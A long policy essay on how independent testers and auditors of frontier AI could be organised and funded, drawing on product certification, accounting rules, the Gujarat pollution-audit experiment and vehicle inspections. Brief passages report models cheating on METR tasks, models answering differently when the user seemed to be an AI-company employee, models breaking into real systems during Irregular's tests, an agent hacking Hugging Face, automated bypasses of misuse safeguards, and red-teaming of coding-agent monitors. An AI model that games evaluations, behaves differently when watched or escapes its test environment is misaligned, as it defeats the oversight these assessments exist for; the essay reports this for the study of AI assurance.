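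The laboratory then sends its report to a validation programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Officials who did none of the testing read the report and ask the laboratory questions. If the answers satisfy them, they issue a certificate for that version of the product. The programme bars laboratories from testing a product if they designed or coded any part of it, wrote its original documentation or have a stake in it.

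The company still picks and pays the tester, but a reviewer who gains nothing from the sale must approve the laboratory's report. A thin report brings more questions and delays the client's certificate, which is bad for the laboratory's business. NIST also runs the programme that accredits the laboratories. In an early survey of the testing programme, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the products they tested.

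The main drawback is delay. A small group of officials has to read every report, and companies have often waited more than a year. In 2024 the queue was so long that NIST began issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of the usual five.

Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, a private laboratory evaluates the product and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, certifies the result. Originally, the manufacturer specified which threats the product should resist. A firewall could therefore pass an evaluation that ignored its weakest feature, much as an AI developer can pass a compliance review against a lax safety framework. The American branch of the scheme now makes companies use security requirements that the government has approved for each type of product.

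Even this division of work can't catch a fault that nobody knows to look for. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from widely used security chips made by Infineon. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The laboratories and the officials were independent of each other, but they had the same idea of what a thorough test included.

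### Audits that tested nothing

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and sold them to several hundred thousand women. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and the company hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The certifier's inspectors announced their visits, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the drums of industrial silicone. Over ten years of visits, the inspectors never had any implants tested and never examined the purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

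When an injured woman sued in Germany, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to act only if evidence suggested that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland could therefore say that it had done what the law required. The European Union changed the law, and its current rules require a certifier to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples, either of the devices or from the production line. Having seen an audit fail for lack of testing, legislators gave the testing to the auditor instead of setting up a separate tester.

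The Peanut Corporation of America tested its products for salmonella, but the results went to the wrong people. Samples repeatedly tested positive, and the company shipped the products anyway. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in its peanut products made more than 700 people ill, and nine died. A private auditor had rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". The *New York Times* reported in March 2009 that the company had known when the auditor was coming, and that he had less than a day to inspect the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce, did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, and was not required to test for it.

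The separate laboratory did its job in this case, but the danger was missed because testing and auditing were split and the results passed through the company. An auditor who asked the laboratory directly for every result from the past year would have seen the positive tests, while one who asked the company for its test certificates might have seen only negative results. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and twice decided not to buy from them.

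Both cases involved fraud, and a determined fraudster might also have deceived a better auditor. Still, neither audit included even a simple physical check of the company's claims.

### UL's three organisations

UL, which began as Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, keeps testing and auditing together but separates them from research and writing standards. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit, studies hazards such as battery fires. UL Standards & Engagement, also a non-profit, writes safety standards. UL Solutions, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, tests products for paying clients and decides whether they may carry the UL mark. It also makes unannounced factory inspections to check that the products being made match the sample that passed.

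One company does both the laboratory work and the follow-up visits, the combination that PIP's customers needed. Separating standards-writing from testing protects against a different danger, that a company selling tests will write standards that require more of them. But UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards, is the majority owner of UL Solutions, so it still gains when the company sells more tests. Two things reduce the temptation. Outsiders, including manufacturers and regulators, sit on the committees that write UL standards, and rival laboratories can also test products against them.

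### What carries over to AI

An AI assessor could immediately adopt the product certifiers' basic rule that the person who runs a test should not also decide whether it was good enough. Organisations that do both jobs can follow this rule without splitting up. The peanut case suggests another simple rule, that testers should send their results directly to the auditor, including runs that are unfavourable to the developer. PIP suggests that auditors should take their own samples. For AI, that could mean running a few tests on the model that customers are using that day, without telling the developer when.

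The best reason for going further and using separate organisations comes from accounting, and it has more to do with trust than accuracy. Investors trust an audit less when the firm doing it has a second role, whether or not the audit is worse. Readers of an AI audit have at least as much reason to be suspicious, because they usually can't see the confidential evidence behind it.

The reassuring results from accounting are harder to apply to AI assessment. DeFond and colleagues credited reputation and lawsuits with keeping auditors honest. An audit firm with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm, and the others pay for its reputation. An AI assessor may have only four or five possible clients, all of whom would hear if it had been difficult with one of them. Its mistakes may also go unnoticed. A bankruptcy exposes an auditor who gave no warning, but if an assessor overlooks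 a model's ability to help with an attack, the model may never be used for one, and the assessor would then appear to have been right.

AI tests are also much less settled than tests of kettles or memory sticks. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same temperature for a kettle's handle, but two competent AI testers may not get similar scores, because so much depends on elicitation. A NIST official can compare a laboratory's report with a published list of requirements, while an official judging an AI test would probably need experience of elicitation. The FIPS 140 model would therefore need more expert, and more expensive, officials in AI than in cryptography.

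Speed may be the greatest difficulty. A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a product, and a manufacturer that changes the cryptography has to go back to the laboratory. That is tolerable for a memory stick, but Brundage and colleagues warn that configuration drift in AI can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Someone would then have to retest the model long before a queue like NIST's had cleared.

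## How testers and auditors earn money, and which can grow

Retesting models every few weeks would be expensive, and much of testers' funding now comes from donors and investors rather than the developers whose models they test. The source of funding affects how fast a tester can hire and which clients it can afford to lose.

### Donors, investors and clients

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Developers give it large numbers of free tokens, so it still depends on them for in-kind support. Its rules on donations have become stricter. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept money from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers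 and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

AVERI, the auditing think tank, doesn't sell audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full $13 million would come to about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes standards for AI companies and would like auditors to check that the companies comply.

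Transluce, also a non-profit, is trying to earn more of its income. Its appeal from around the end of 2025, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, sought $11 million and put earned revenue at about 20% of Transluce's funding. Transluce hopes to build that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers won't fund. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, its software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and so do METR and Apollo Research, which assess developers' models.

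FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests models' safeguards, takes the opposite view to METR on fees. Its page *We are committed to transparency* says it charges developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies. Both policies are defensible, since METR avoids pressure from paying clients and FAR.AI avoids spending charitable money on work that rich companies could buy.

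Apollo Research operated as a non-profit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) wrote that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a non-profit would find it hard to meet that demand at scale. It raised money from investors to build products, while donors still pay for some of its research and policy work. One of its three board seats is reserved for an independent director who may put the mission first, though the other two directors could presumably outvote them.

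The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and can block a harmful action or steer the agent back on course. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the customers as security teams and engineers who run such agents.

Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has raised $80 million from venture capital firms and other investors at a valuation of $450 million. It has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), so the valuation comes to nearly $13 million per employee. Investors who pay that much presumably expect it to do more than test a few developers' models. Alice, another Israeli company, already attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release and also serves businesses that use AI, which run simulated attacks to find data leaks in their own systems. Alice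 raised $140 million in August at a valuation between $700 million and $1 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*.

Goodfire raised slightly more than Alice in a single round, announcing a $150 million investment at a $1.25 billion valuation in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. But it is not really an assessor. Its customers use its platform to study what happens inside a model and change how the model behaves.

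Accounting and certification firms earn their income from fees charged to the companies they check. They are much larger than the specialist testers and already have sales teams, training programmes and thousands of clients.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main sources of money | What it provides | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | Tests, risk assessments and research | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff |
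| AVERI | Non-profit | Donations | Research on auditing and its standards | 14 budgeted |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations, some earned revenue | Tests and analysis software | – |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, customers, some donations | Tests, research and Watcher | 15–20 in January 2026, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate |
| Irregular | Venture-backed company | Investors and developers' fees | Security tests | About 35 |
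| Goodfire | Venture-backed company | Investors and customers | A platform for understanding and changing models | – |
| Big Four accounting firms | Networks of partnerships | Clients' fees | Audits, tax advice and consulting | About 1.5 million in total |
| UL Solutions | Listed company | Clients' fees | Product tests and certification | About 15,000 |

### Is auditing the better business?

Eric Ho, who had co-founded a recruiting company, posted a list of businesses that might make AI safer (*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, 2023). He thought that if separate organisations did the testing and the auditing, the auditor would be "more scalable and the better business", because testing for dangerous capabilities would probably remain "quite manual for some time". By "scalable" he presumably meant that an auditor could take on more clients without hiring staff at the same rate.

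Ho pictured software that would track whether a company followed a list of practices, with staff doing the rest. He also expected that every company deploying frontier models would need an audit, which would give auditors far more customers than if they audited only developers. He offered no figures, and the claim is one sentence in a long list he called a "brain dump". Ho didn't start an audit firm. Work-Bench's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* identifies him as Goodfire's chief executive.

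Ho's claim depends on how much of each job an assessor can reuse for its next client.

| Stage | Reusable | New for each client |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a test | Tasks, test environment and basic harness | Access terms, and the tools and prompts that suit the model |
| Running and scoring it | Scoring programs and automated attacks | Investigating odd failures and suspicious successes |
| Planning an audit | Questions based on a law or shared standard | Questions based on the developer's own safety framework |
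| Gathering evidence for it | Software that collects logs and approvals | Interviews, and tracing a decision through the company |
| Reaching a conclusion | A standard form of report | Judging whether a breach matters |

A SOC 2 report is the best example of a reusable audit. An accounting firm checks a company's controls over customers' data against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the same criteria apply to a start-up and a bank. Goodfire announced that it had passed such an audit in May 2026. An audit of a developer's safety framework is much less reusable. One developer may promise to test a model before release and another to test it whenever its computing power grows by a set amount, so the auditor has to write new questions for each. If a law required the same things of every developer, frontier audits would be more reusable, like SOC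 2 audits.

Testers can reuse their software, but much of the work is getting it to run on a new model. Brundage and colleagues list problems such as faults that appear only after hours of testing, tight limits on requests, and developers who update a model halfway through the tests. Confidentiality rules such as METR's also limit what staff can learn from each other, since someone struggling with one developer's model may not hear about a trick that worked on another's.

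Whether testing or auditing costs less per client can depend on the number of clients. In an invented example, a tester spends $2 million a year keeping its tasks and software up to date, plus $300,000 on each client. An auditor spends only $200,000 a year on its methods but $400,000 on each client, because interviews take time. With five clients, each test costs $700,000 and each audit $440,000. With 50 clients, each test costs $340,000 and each audit $404,000. The costs are equal at 18 clients, and testing is cheaper above that number.

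Twelve companies had safety frameworks in 2025, which is short of 18, so on these figures Ho would be right about frontier developers. He could be wrong about a wider market if testers could use the same tests there, but a bank that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks account details has little use for a test of whether a model can help someone make a toxin. To reach 50 clients, the tester would probably have to build a second set of tests.

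Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo warned about this in a comment on Ho's post. He imagined an organisation that sets out to test the most advanced models but finds that only a few companies build them, while many others would pay for tests of ordinary applications. The organisation gradually shifts to the paying work, and at each step its leaders can tell themselves that growth will help the mission. He also feared that a company that built a product to subsidise its research would move its best people to the product when money was short.

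Apollo now faces some of the same pressures. In May it described testing today's models as its second research priority, behind studying how future models might come to deceive their developers. It gave a scientific reason, that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and it still considers testing central to its research. Nothing suggests that its product, Watcher, caused the change. But Apollo's investors put in money for that product, so Apollo will have to keep some of its best engineers working on it even when a developer wants another test.

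### What AI agents can take over

Ho's reason for preferring auditing is weaker now than it was in 2023, when people did most of the testing work. AI agents can now write much of the software a test needs, build the environment it runs in, read thousands of transcripts overnight and carry out some of the attacks. Transluce reports that small, specialised models automatically found ways past the safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse on every frontier system it tested.

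People are still needed to decide whether a result is genuine, as METR found when its reviewers removed successes that GPT-5.4 had got by cheating. In research described by Krywko, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so part of the reviewers' job may be getting harder. Even after automating a thousand runs, a tester may not know whether the model would behave the same way with an ordinary customer.

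Agents can take over much of an auditor's routine work too. An agent could compare every release date with the approval records and list the gaps, whereas a human auditor would check only a sample. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditing to rely heavily on automation because it has to grow much faster than financial auditing did. A human auditor would still have to interview the engineer who bypassed an approval and decide whether that was a harmless exception or a habit.

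If agents do most of the repetitive work in both jobs, each business will mainly sell the judgement of a few experienced people. Auditing would then lose much of the advantage Ho saw in it.

Some testers are also moving towards methods that need more people. In September, Apollo Research tested the monitoring of OpenAI's coding agent by trying to get attacks past it from outside. Apollo's *From Research to Product* later announced that the company would shift from this kind of testing to embedded evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the one in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an evaluator embedded at one developer can't work for others at the same time, so embedded evaluation would grow about as fast as Apollo could hire.

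### When a shared test goes wrong

Reusing a test saves money, but it also repeats any mistake in the test. In May 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during Irregular's security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. The break-ins looked like four unrelated failures because the companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed they were all part of the same issue.

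Irregular told the developers involved about the fault in late July. When a reporter asked in August whether any other clients had had the same problem, the company declined to say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its investigation was still going on, which is a fair reason to be careful. But the public had no other way to find out how far the fault had spread, because contracts between testers and developers are usually confidential.

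An audit firm can also repeat a mistake across its clients. If its standard questions don't cover whether the tested model was the one released, every developer it audits can pass with test results from a different model. That mistake could last longer than Irregular's, because a missing question is harder to notice than a computer break-in.

### How quickly tests and audits go out of date

A test result describes one model used in one way, so it becomes less useful when the developer replaces the model or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. An audit's finding that a developer kept its promises in 2026 remains true in 2027, but it is weak evidence of what the developer is doing by then. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors study slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, use software to monitor settings that can change overnight,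 and carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

Testing methods become outdated, as do test results. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* puts the useful life of testing methods at months. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing against rigid government standards, but METR's research supports the point. METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. If the best model can manage tasks that take a person four hours, and the hardest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, models would catch up with the test in 14 months at that pace.

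The tester would then need longer tasks, and would have to pay skilled people to attempt them to find out how long they take a person. A 64-hour task would occupy each of them for more than a week and a half, and AI agents can't replace them because the aim is to measure how long humans take. Agents can make new tests cheaper to write and run, but the human comparison becomes more expensive as models improve.

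Audit methods should last longer than tests, because laws and safety frameworks usually change more slowly than models. This supports Ho's view that auditing is easier to scale. But short-lived tests also bring repeat business. A developer that releases six important models a year might buy six rounds of testing and one audit, so a tester could earn more from each client even while spending more to update its tests.

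### Five clients and a 15% limit

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client. If a listed company or other public-interest organisation supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs the audit opinion. After five years, it must normally give up the audit. Under stricter British rules, a firm must resign if it expects such a client to regularly supply more than 10% of its fees.

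If an AI auditor has five frontier developers as clients and none may supply more than 15% of its fees, the five together can supply at most 75%. With a 10% limit, they can supply at most 50%.

If each of the five developers pays $1 million, the auditor needs total fees of at least $6.7 million to meet the 15% limit, including $1.7 million from other customers. To meet the 10% limit, it needs $10 million, including $5 million from other customers. Unequal fees make the limits harder to meet. If one developer pays $2 million and the other four pay $1 million each, the 10% limit requires total fees of $20 million, including $14 million from other customers. An auditor funded only by developers' fees would need at least seven developers paying equal fees under the 15% limit, or ten under the 10% limit.

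An auditor can reduce its dependence on a developer by earning the rest of its income from businesses that use AI, the obvious other source, but those clients may come to share the developer's interest in a mild opinion. For example, the auditor might also check a bank whose chatbot runs on one of the developer's models. Before signing a contract with the developer, the bank would want the auditor to be frank about the model. Once the bank has built its customer service around the model, an adverse opinion on the developer would be expensive and inconvenient for the bank, so it might prefer a milder one.

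Selling products creates a different problem. Apollo sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, and has also looked for weaknesses in monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Finding that a developer's own monitor is weak could help Apollo sell Watcher, even if its researchers never think about sales. Apollo's work with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found there is useful, but readers of its findings would want to know that it also sells a monitor.

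Grants don't count as fees, although an assessor can depend as much on a donor as on a client. METR used to cap donations from developers' employees at just under half of its funding, more than three times the accountants' 15% limit. Government money can help spread the risk, but it may bring political pressure of the kind the US centre has faced. If insurers or an industry levy paid for audits, an auditor might not need so many other customers.

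A fee limit would also favour the largest firms. For one of the Big Four, a $1 million audit is a tiny fraction of its fees, but the partner in charge may still depend on that client for much of their career, as Andersen's partners in Houston did on Enron. A new specialist firm would exceed any limit at first, because all of its fees would come from one client. Delaying the limit by several years would give specialists time to find other clients, though their early audits would need closer inspection.

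Savings also matter, because they can help an assessor survive the loss of a client. At AVERI's budgeted cost per person, $80 million would support Irregular's 35 staff for about five years without any fees, or less if its computing bills are high. Irregular could therefore risk offending a developer, at least for a while. But its investors may expect growth that is hard to achieve without the biggest AI developers as clients.

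### How many experts there are

Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time specialists, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Commercial testers such as Irregular employ some more. Most of these people are testers. The number who also know how to audit a company must be much smaller, because hardly anyone has yet audited a developer's compliance with its safety framework.

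AI developers compete with testing organisations for the same staff. Barnes described hiring as METR's main constraint and wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it partly a fundraising problem. Brundage told Kahn that the shortage could be overcome with "dream teams" drawn from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. Each team might need only one or two frontier testers, so the same number of testers could staff more teams. The other members would have to recognise when a question was beyond their expertise.

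Hiring beginners increases capacity more slowly than headcount. Suppose 300 experienced specialists take on 300 newcomers in a year. If the specialists spend a quarter of their time on training and the newcomers work at half speed, the field can do the work of 375 experienced people, only 25% more than before. If the field doubles its staff again the next year, only a quarter of its 1,200 people will have more than two years' experience, even if nobody leaves for a developer.

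A legal deadline could lead audit firms to skip the training. One might hire a single former tester and 30 graduates, give every developer the same 200 questions, and have an AI agent check the answers against documents. The former tester would sign 40 reports a year and read few transcripts. Each report could describe the documents accurately but fail to mention that a test used a weak harness, because the only person who knew to ask about it didn't have time. Developers that passed a cheap audit would have little reason to complain about it.

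The riskiest models could get the worst audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have little money compared with developers, and that the threat of lawsuits might lead them to turn down the most dangerous systems. If careful firms refused that work, a developer required to have an audit could still hire a firm that understood the danger less well. An overseer could check firms' records for early signs of this, such as senior staff spending fewer hours on each audit, or a firm finding no breaches at any of its clients in a year.

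## Who should pay the auditor

An auditor that finds a serious breach can report it and risk losing the client, or hide it and risk exposure. If it cares only about money, it will report the breach only when

p × L > V

Here p is the chance that someone later exposes the omission, L is what the auditor would then lose, and V is the value of keeping the client. The inequality simplifies an argument in *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) about why large accounting firms might be more independent than small ones.

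Suppose an auditor has five developers as clients, earns a profit of $200,000 a year from each and expects to keep them all for five years. Ignoring interest, each client is worth $1 million. The auditor discovers that one developer released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, and knows that the developer will dismiss it if it reports the breach. Reporting would therefore cost the auditor $1 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that a whistleblower exposes its silence and all five clients leave, so its expected loss is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000, and it does better financially by keeping quiet. An auditor with 40 such clients would expect to lose $4 million by keeping quiet and would do better to report the breach.

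When all clients are worth the same, the chance of exposure needed to keep an auditor honest is one divided by the number of clients, or 20% for an auditor with five clients and 2.5% for one with 40. If the developer would dismiss the auditor only half the time, these figures halve.

Reforms work by changing one or more of the three terms. The table shows how several reforms, applied one at a time, would affect the auditor with five clients.

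| Change | Expected loss from hiding the breach (p × L) | Value of keeping the client (V) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| An inspector rechecks a fifth of audits and always finds hidden breaches | $1.4 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A court fines the auditor $6 million if someone exposes it | $1.1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Every developer must change auditors after two more years | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | No |
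| A public body assigns the auditor and fixes its fee | $0.5 million | Nothing | Yes |

Rotation fails in this example because it makes every client less valuable, which reduces the auditor's temptation and its possible loss equally. Rotation would work better if the next auditor were likely to find what the last one had hidden, or if an exposed auditor also lost clients it would otherwise have won.

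The inequality covers only whether an auditor reports what it finds. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, says that DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor with no reason to hide anything is still of little use if its fee is too low to pay for a proper search.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to have an environmental audit every year. The plants choose and pay the auditors, who visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit a plant more than three years in a row and can lose their licence for false reports.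 Even with these rules, many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, which were all those eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

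- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

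Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges measured the same pollutant at these plants and found 59% of their readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

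Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This result also counts against the view that auditors who work closely with clients can't help being biased, whatever their incentives.

The plants also responded to the reform by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14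 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected punishment.

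The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing the harm from pollution.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks, because every plant in the reformed group got all four together. There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which came a year later. The pollution auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. When the colleges finally back-checked some plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants.

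Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would be less effective, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. Adopting only the central pool would therefore mean adopting an untested reform.

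AI assessors could adopt some parts more easily than others. An inspector could back-check an auditor's account of when safeguards went live against the same logs. Test scores are harder to back-check because they depend heavily on elicitation. A bonus for matching the inspector's score would encourage testers to copy the inspector's method, including its mistakes. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. That risk would be greater in a field where most experts know each other.

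### When customers choose their inspector

Even when the fee is fixed, inspectors have a reason to be lenient if customers can choose who inspects them. New York State fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests, so stations can't compete for customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and a station that lost a driver could also lose years of repair work.

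Inspection stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers estimate that this increase equals about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The effect was small, but it appeared only where customers could take their business elsewhere. Rivals made no difference at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities. They also made little difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New stations responded most strongly to nearby rivals, presumably because they still had to win customers.

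A study of Chile suggests that the New York evidence may understate the problem. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, analysed more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a new competitor arrived, the chance of passing at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the failure rate. Nearby monitors recorded about 20% more air pollution.

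The change was greatest when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. Most New York drivers already had several stations to choose from, which could explain why one more hardly mattered. Barahona and colleagues recommend letting firms compete for a contract to be the only inspector in an area, as already happens in countries including Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Another option is to license several firms but assign each driver to one, and charge drivers to switch.

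A developer choosing among three or four auditors may prefer a lenient one, as a driver may when choosing a garage for a vehicle inspection, so licensing more auditors could make audits more lenient. Unlike most drivers, developers also have a reason to want a strict auditor, since a bank may refuse to buy from a developer whose audit it doesn't trust. But that reason is weak if the bank can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

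### A pooled fund or a levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on the paper's 2025 figures. Even the smallest contribution could buy up to ten audits at the second of the four assurance levels, if each cost about $1 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund would rotate the assessors working with each developer.

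A developer could no longer punish an assessor by cancelling its contract, but it could still put pressure on the fund. Suppose four developers spend $100 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, and each contributes 0.05% of its spending. The fund receives $100 million, half of it from the largest developer. If contributions are voluntary, that developer could threaten to leave, and the fund's managers might avoid assessors it dislikes. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. That may be the quickest way to start, but it would give developers influence over the fund's rules before outsiders had much say.

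If a compulsory levy on developers funded audits, a developer could not pressure an auditor by threatening to leave. Brundage and colleagues list levies run by an industry body or an independent organisation among the alternatives to developer payment, and note that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing. Who chose the auditor would depend on who ran the levy, and an industry body would be poorly suited to running it. Developers could also lobby for a lower rate, or for rules that directed the money to easy tests.

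Either arrangement could pay for both testing and auditing, but it is especially useful for testing, because a good set of cyberattack tasks can be used to test every developer's models and no single developer has much reason to pay for maintaining it. For audits, the fund would need rules on how much to spend on each company. Otherwise it might spend the same amount on a developer with well-organised records as on one whose records take months to sort out.

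### Insurers as paymasters

Insurance and inspection have long been linked. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, one of which later certified the breast implant manufacturer PIP.

An insurer that covers a developer for harm its models cause would either choose and pay the assessor or offer a lower premium to developers with a good report. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as well suited to pay for audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A lenient auditor would soon cost the insurer money, at least if claims were frequent enough to reveal the auditor's mistakes.

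But insurers also want to sell cover. If two insurers were competing for a large developer's business, the one with the less demanding auditor might win, just as a lenient inspection garage attracts drivers. An insurer might also prefer an auditor that exaggerated risks, to justify a higher premium.

The limit on a policy creates a bigger gap. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million. If a model helps to cause $50 billion of damage, the insurer loses $500 million, the same amount it would lose if the damage were only $500 million. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for checks on data leaks and faulty products, but much less reason to pay for tests that matter mainly in a catastrophe. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too widespread to insure the way car accidents are, and want liability laws that make clear who must pay for harm. Some policies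 may not cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to hold explicit cover.

Having insurers pay therefore works better for audits of everyday security and product safety than for dangerous-capability testing. The government could require higher coverage limits, but insurers might refuse to offer them.

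### Regulators, donors and customers

A fund run by a regulator would be the closest match to the Gujarat experiment, particularly if the regulator assigned assessors and could punish developers based on the assessors' findings. Its money could come from taxes or a levy on developers. The regulator would have its own reasons to want a mild report, such as having recently told ministers that a developer was safe, and a government could cut the fund's budget if it disliked the results. A regulator-run fund suits compliance audits well because the regulator already decides what the law requires. The fund could also pay for tests that rely on secret information if it could hire people with security clearances.

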